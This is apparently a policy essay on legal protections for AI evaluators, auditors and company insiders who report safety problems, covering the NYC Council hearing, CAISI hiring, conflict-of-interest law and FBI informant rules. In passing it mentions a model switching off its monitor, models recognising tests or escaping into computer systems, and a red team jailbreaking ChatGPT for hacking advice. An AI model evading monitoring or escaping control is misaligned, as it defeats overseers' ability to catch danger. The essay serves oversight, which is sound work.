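Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by signing a contract, but the contract may give the developer some control over what they publish. When METR released its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, a condition METR had not accepted for any of its other published reports. The terms of the 2026 Hugging Face review were much better for readers because the evaluators could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important.

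The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI limits companies' power to veto outside research. Companies that sign its safety chapter, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done, promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models on the EU market. They also promise not to retaliate, by lawsuit or technical means, over testing or publication. The evaluators must leave users' confidential data alone and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. The promise protects only evaluators the company has accepted, and the code is voluntary.

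Companies can also choose to loosen their contracts. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, to help them repair their software. The original terms restricted what these partners could share. After complaints that a few large firms were keeping vital information to themselves, Anthropic allowed partners to share information with government agencies, journalists and the public, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Quartz (2026) adds that they must follow the norms of responsible disclosure. The partners were looking for flaws in other software, not judging Anthropic's safety, but the change shows that a developer's contract can allow contact with officials even when it covers a very sensitive model.

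### Why the law leaves evaluators out

Suppose Ines works for a nonprofit that tests the models of Nora's company for free. She learns that the company's risk report omits the test in which the model switched off its monitor. She tells the California Attorney General, and the company ends the nonprofit's access.

SB 53 does not help her, and LawAI points out that the law gives evaluators no protection even for taking part in a government investigation. A state appeals court held in *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013) that California's general whistleblower statute covers reports about outsiders' wrongdoing as well as an employer's own. But the statute restrains only her employer, so it would help her only if the nonprofit fired her, perhaps to regain the developer's favour. The developer could cut off the nonprofit without violating the statute.

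The trade-secret immunity of 2016 would protect Ines, but the company could still sue her or the nonprofit for breach of contract. A subpoena from the Attorney General for the nonprofit's records would be safer, because a private contract generally does not excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena. But his office would first have to know that the nonprofit had relevant records.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the same gap. Gitau and colleagues would close it by changing the bill's "covered individual" to "covered person" and including evaluators with a written access agreement. In federal law, "person" includes organisations, so the nonprofit could then bring its own claim.

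The bill forbids retaliation by employers, so its definition of "employer" would also have to change. Gitau and colleagues would widen it to include any organisation that can influence an evaluator's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays the evaluator. They cite the existing law on federal contractors' staff as a precedent.

The new wording would let Ines's nonprofit sue over its lost access, but the bill's remedies suit employees better. Double back pay would give nothing to an evaluator who worked for free. A court would need to restore the access, and the company might have replaced the model by the time it did. The company could also wait for the agreement to expire and decline to renew it, which would make retaliation harder to prove. Congress could reduce both problems by letting courts order temporary access while a case continues. None of this would help Omar, whose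 chatbot is public.

### The auditors in the White House accord

Outside auditors will soon have a more formal role. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

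On 3 December officials met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns, and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

- **31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for stopping models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
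- **31 January 2027:** minimum standards for internal controls are in place, and the companies "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

The auditors are awkwardly due a month before the standards they would presumably check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, likewise puts both the control standards and the board reviews in January.

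Under these milestones, auditors have no right or duty to report to the government. The only body explicitly assigned to review compliance is a committee of the company's own board. Each company also chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who embarrasses one client may lose the others. An auditing firm's employee who found that Nora's test was missing from the risk report would have the same weak protection as Ines.

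US financial law handles this better. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company must tell its management and make sure the board's audit committee knows. If they do not deal with it, the auditor reports formally to the board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must give the SEC its report by the end of the next business day. Nobody can bring a private lawsuit against the auditor over its conclusions in that report.

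A similar law for AI would need a government office that can read the reports, and should cover serious dangers as well as illegal acts. Until Congress passes one, the companies could let auditors confidentially report anything they find to federal and state officials by adding one clause to the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December.

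## Bringing insiders into government work

Officials who receive a warning about an AI model need someone who can judge the warning, and most people with that skill work for AI companies or used to. A government can question them in public, take them on as temporary advisers, hire them, or ask them to stay in their jobs and report confidentially.

| Role | What the government gains | What the person is promised | What can go wrong |
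|---|---|---|---|
| Public witness | Sworn answers that others can check | Protection against retaliation, under some laws | She gives only general opinions, or reveals a secret and the company sues |
| Temporary adviser | Up-to-date expertise for a few months | She can usually keep her outside job | She advises on rules that affect her own employer |
| Government employee | Someone who can run tests and read logs every day | A salary and the legal protections of public employees | She favours a past or future employer, or loses the job for political reasons |
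| Confidential source | Continuing information from inside the company | An effort to hide her identity, and sometimes money | The company identifies her, or a court throws out her evidence |

### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026, 106 people spoke at a New York City Council hearing on the dangers of AI, which lasted just over ten hours, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Three of them were former insiders: Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, whose team tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy executives.

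Meta agreed early to attend the hearing, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted only after the office of Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceX's AI unit did not attend even after receiving a subpoena. The New York City Council calls this subpoena its first on record against a private actor. Menin had planned since taking office to subpoena private parties, as Inside Political Law's *New York City Council Poised to Reinvigorate Investigative Authorities* (2026) reported in January.

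According to TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI*, SpaceX agreed to answer questions two days after the City Council said it would go to court, and an executive testified by video on 16 October. The Council did not need a judge's order to make the company, which was worth more than $2 trillion, testify.

On 5 October, Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none could. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied, "I don't know", and said that a 1% chance would be as unacceptable as 20%, and that companies should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the reply "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). But an invented percentage would have told the Council very little. The Council would have learned more by asking who at OpenAI decides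 whether the case is strong enough, and whether the company has ever abandoned a training run because the case was too weak.

Menin also asked the four companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal or outside test, according to Swissinfo's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*. Even an evasive answer is useful, because legislators can compare it with what the company does later.

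The former insiders mostly gave forecasts and opinions. Coxon thought it more likely than not that humanity would lose control of AI, according to Ya Libnan (2026). He told the Council that the "kill switch" one of its bills would require for rogue systems might help in the short term but would not be enough without a slowdown (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). Legislators can use that advice, but they could have got it from an outside expert. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two and a half years earlier, so he was unlikely to know much about its current models.

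Devin Kim, one of the first employees of xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, gave more specific evidence at the second hearing, testifying that the company had considered tasteful nudes acceptable. SpaceX's witness stressed safety and would not discuss Kim's dismissal. Menin said it took her only seconds to produce sexualised images of herself with Grok, the company's chatbot, and called SpaceX's testimony not credible, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX*.

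Kim has a stake in the matter. In June he sued xAI and SpaceX, alleging that they had fired him for pressing for safeguards, according to Știrile ProTV's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, acuzată că a concediat ilegal un inginer*. Menin's experiment was valuable because anyone could repeat it without having to trust Kim. It confirmed what Grok could produce, though not what managers had approved.

None of the three insiders at the first hearing still worked for the company they criticised. A current employee in New York would have some protection, since section 740 covers testimony to an elected local body. But the 2016 trade-secret immunity covers only confidential disclosures, so her company could sue if she revealed a secret test result in open session. She would do better to give the result privately to the Council's lawyers and limit her public testimony to what the company has already published.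 One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay, which might persuade more current employees to come forward.

### Who joins the government's testing bodies

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and works with Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it. The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall while Burns was still in the hiring process, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

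NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. Fall, who had worked in government, including at the Energy Department, resigned in July. CAISI lost two directors in about three months, one of them apparently because of his experience inside an AI company.

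Britain's AI Security Institute has done better at recruiting and keeping such people. Its staff of about 100 includes former OpenAI and Google employees, according to Satariano and Mozur's *مختبر بريطاني متطور يرصد المخاطر الكامنة في الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Jade Leung, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, became vice-chair in September 2026 and also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

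Experts can also come from outside industry. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His team got the then-newest version of ChatGPT to give hacking advice in about six hours.

Money explains part of the difference between the two countries. The British institute has about £66 million a year and CAISI has $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. Salaries are a problem too. Most US federal employees earn less than $200,000, so an engineer on Anthropic's median pay of about $557,000 would give up more than $350,000 a year to join CAISI.

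### Shares, secrets and the way back

If Nora left her company for CAISI but kept her shares, the law would limit what she could work on, even if she promised to be fair. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to work personally and substantially on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the employee broke the law wilfully.

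With $1 million in her old company's shares, Nora would have to recuse herself from any test of its models. She might have to stay out of tests of its rivals as well, since a bad result for one developer can help another. She could even be barred from working on a testing standard if it applied to only a handful of frontier developers. Because CAISI works with so few companies, she would have little left to do.

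Selling the shares solves most of this, but staff at a private company can often sell only at certain times, and an exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded shares. CAISI could give Nora other work until the next sale, or an official could grant a waiver if her stake was too small to influence her. Employees who have to sell to avoid a conflict may be able to postpone the tax on their gains.

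Even after selling, she would normally stay out of cases involving her old company for a year if a reasonable person would doubt her impartiality. An ethics official can authorise an exception. A sensible exception would let her explain how the company's monitoring works but have somebody else grade its models.

A temporary adviser has a different conflict of interest, because she can keep her company job and salary. The government can appoint her as a "special government employee" for up to 130 days a year, but section 208 treats her employer's financial interests as her own. Officials can waive section 208 for members of advisory committees when they need a member's expertise badly enough. They can safely ask such an adviser how a test works, but if they let her draft the standard for passing it, her employer gains an advantage, or at least people will suspect so.

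Section 1905 of the same title protects the secrets that companies give to the government. A federal employee who discloses them without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose her job. The section does not allow Nora to bring her old company's secrets to CAISI. Her contract still applies, and the trade-secret immunity covers only reports of a suspected violation. She may use her general skills, such as spotting when a model has recognised a test, but CAISI should ask the company for documents.

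The rules are weaker once Nora returns to industry. By its wording, section 1905 appears to cover ordinary employees only while they are in government. If she moved from CAISI to a rival developer, trade-secret law and any confidentiality agreement would be the main protection for what she had seen. Section 207 permanently bars her from representing a company before the federal government on a specific case she worked on, and it bars some senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year. Neither restriction stops her from taking the job or advising the company behind the scenes. But while she is still in government, she must stay out of a company's cases as soon as she starts negotiating with it for a job.

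Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026). He had left government five years earlier, so most waiting periods for former officials would have ended long before he joined. In Britain, the government can delay a senior official's new job for up to two years or attach conditions to it.

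### The charge of industry capture

Critics of this recruitment fear capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. A tester who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to report that its new model is unsafe, and recusal rules don't cover a job she hasn't yet discussed with anyone.

The British institute also depends on companies for voluntary access to their models. Because it could lose that access, it has a reason to be tactful, whoever works there. In September 2026 it published a letter saying that Anthropic had let nobody outside the United States have its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until a US review, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The minister later said that the institute was testing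 the latest generation. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

OpenAI has also pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money pays for research grants, so it gives OpenAI little direct influence over the people testing its models. It would still be better for a testing body to take no money from the companies it tests.

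The institute's results are evidence that the industry has not captured it. Satariano and Mozur report that its staff found serious weaknesses in every leading model they tested, and it publishes its research. But companies usually welcome a list of flaws they can fix, so a public finding that a company should delay a profitable release would be stronger evidence of independence.

An agency that refused to hire insiders would have to rely on the companies to explain their own logs, so it would not be independent. The case for hiring them is stronger, provided they sell their shares and someone without ties to the company signs each result. Burns's removal raised a different problem, because applicants cannot protect themselves by following the ethics rules if officials reject people over a quarrel with their former employer.

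### Confidential sources inside a company

In the United States, the FBI runs confidential sources under guidelines that the Attorney General issued in 2006 and has since revised. The FBI investigates crimes and threats to national security, so it might take an interest in a model that helps people build biological weapons even if the company has broken no law. It would have less reason to recruit someone who merely thought her company's tests were careless.

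Before using a source, agents must check her identity, criminal record, motives and relationship to the people she will report on. They must also review her reliability regularly, but in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found a backlog in the reviews of long-serving sources. He also found that the FBI was paying sources about $42 million a year.

Agents must tell the source several things that she may not want to hear:

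- The FBI will try to protect her identity but cannot guarantee it. A judge may order prosecutors to reveal it if a defendant needs it for a fair trial.
- The FBI cannot promise her immunity. Only prosecutors can make that kind of deal.
- She may not break the law unless she has specific authorisation, and she is responsible for anything she does beyond it.

The FBI may pay for information, and larger payments need more senior approval. It cannot make payment depend on a conviction, since that would give the source a reason to lie.

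The guidelines let officials authorise some crimes in advance, such as buying stolen data from a thief. They must put the authorisation in writing, limit its duration and find that the benefits outweigh the risks. For the most serious crimes, a senior prosecutor must also agree. Nobody may authorise violence, obstruction of justice, or a search that would be illegal if an agent did it. An agent therefore could not approve a plan for Nora to break into her manager's account or bug a meeting room. If an agent casually told her to go ahead, she could face charges, and the agent's permission might not be a valid defence.

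### When an employee's search becomes the government's

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private people. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court let prosecutors use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. So if Nora copies a log on her own initiative and sends it to the FBI, agents can read it without a warrant. Under *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), officials may repeat a private person's search but generally may not go further without a warrant. If Nora sends a locked drive on which she has opened only one file, agents should get a warrant before opening the rest.

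If a government investigator asks an insider to look for more information, she can become an agent of the government, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to what she does. To decide whether she has, federal courts in California consider whether officials knew of the search and went along with it, and whether she meant to help law enforcement or had purposes of her own.

Payment can turn a private search into a government search. In *United States v. Walther* (1981), an airline employee opened a suitcase hoping for a reward from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had paid him for earlier tips. Nobody had asked him to open that suitcase, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, treated his search as a government search and excluded the cocaine he found from evidence. Paying an AI engineer for every useful file could create the same problem.

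An insider's disloyalty does not by itself violate a company's constitutional rights. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed a government informant to testify about what the union leader Jimmy Hoffa had said in front of him. Nora could probably report what she hears in meetings and sees in her normal work, even after the FBI has recruited her. The legal risk begins when an agent tells her to look in folders she has no work reason to open. It would help prosecutors that the company lets her open them, but a company does not give its staff access so that they can search on the FBI's behalf.

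If a court rules that a search was illegal, the company can usually keep the evidence out of its criminal trial, along with anything investigators found because of it. Individual managers have a weaker claim, since the Ninth Circuit makes them show a personal connection to the place or files searched. Courts seldom exclude such evidence in civil cases, so a civil suit over a misleading risk report might still go ahead.

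Agents can avoid the problem by asking Nora only about what she already knows, then using a warrant or subpoena to get the file from the company.

### Two hackers who became informants

Governments have more experience with informants in computer crime than in AI, and the case of Albert Gonzalez shows how badly using an informant can go. Police arrested him in 2003 for withdrawing cash with counterfeit cards. He then helped the US Secret Service infiltrate Shadowcrew, an online market for stolen card data, which led to 28 arrests. The agency kept him on as a paid informant.

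Gonzalez went on stealing while he worked for the Secret Service. He and his accomplices took more than 100 million card numbers from companies including the retailer TJX and the payment company Heartland. Prosecutors alleged that he also used what he learned from agents to warn his associates. He was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2010. The agency needed to watch what else he was doing, because his early help was real and checking his information for accuracy would have missed the danger.

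Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking group LulzSec, agreed to cooperate as soon as the FBI confronted him in June 2011. He worked under close supervision, helped identify eight other hackers and, according to prosecutors, helped prevent or limit more than 300 attacks. Sentencing guidelines recommended at least 21 years, but in 2014 a judge sentenced him to the seven months he had already served.

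Even Monsegur's case raises the concern that an informant who suggests targets may cause the crimes he reports. While he was cooperating, hackers stole data from the intelligence company Stratfor and moved it to a server that the FBI controlled. Jeremy Hammond, who was sentenced to ten years for that attack, said that Monsegur had also given him foreign government websites to attack.

The comparison with AI staff is weak for three reasons. Prosecutors could threaten Gonzalez and Monsegur with long sentences, but they can't threaten Nora, who has committed no crime. The FBI also had no office to which it could send LulzSec a subpoena, whereas an AI company must produce its records on demand, so investigators need an informant there mainly to tell them what to demand. And most of what happens at an AI company is lawful, so a source there would pass on legitimate business secrets along with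 any evidence of danger.

Victor, the manager who lied to the Defense Department, is more like Monsegur because he could trade information for leniency. Like Gonzalez, both Victor and Nora may understand the technology much better than the agents supervising them. If Nora told the FBI that she needed to run one more dangerous test to get proof, the agents would need their own expert to tell them whether that was true.

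### Whether companies would hide safety information

Companies that suspect informants can respond by letting fewer people see the evidence. OpenAI's leak inquiry in September 2026 shows how seriously a developer may take the threat. Companies can also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had begun confining some projects to small groups, partly out of fear of foreign spies.

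If a company cut the number of people who could read its test logs from 200 to ten, it would find a leaker more easily, but 190 people who might have noticed a hazard would no longer see the logs. OpenAI's responders misread the July server crash partly because they did not know what colleagues had seen. Dividing up safety information to stop leaks makes that kind of failure more likely.

This is a good reason to reserve confidential sources for suspected crimes or grave dangers that investigators cannot examine in another way. A public hotline is less likely to provoke restrictions, because employees decide what to report without an agent directing them. Legislatures could also require developers to show dangerous-capability test results to every employee responsible for catastrophic risk, and to record the reason whenever they remove someone's access.

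Investigators can protect informants by making their requests harder to trace. A demand for one specific log, sent to one company a week after an engineer saw it, practically identifies her. If the Attorney General had grounds to ask every large developer for the logs of all tests in which a model interfered with its monitoring, Nora's log would arrive among many others, and her company would have much less reason to suspect that anyone had talked.
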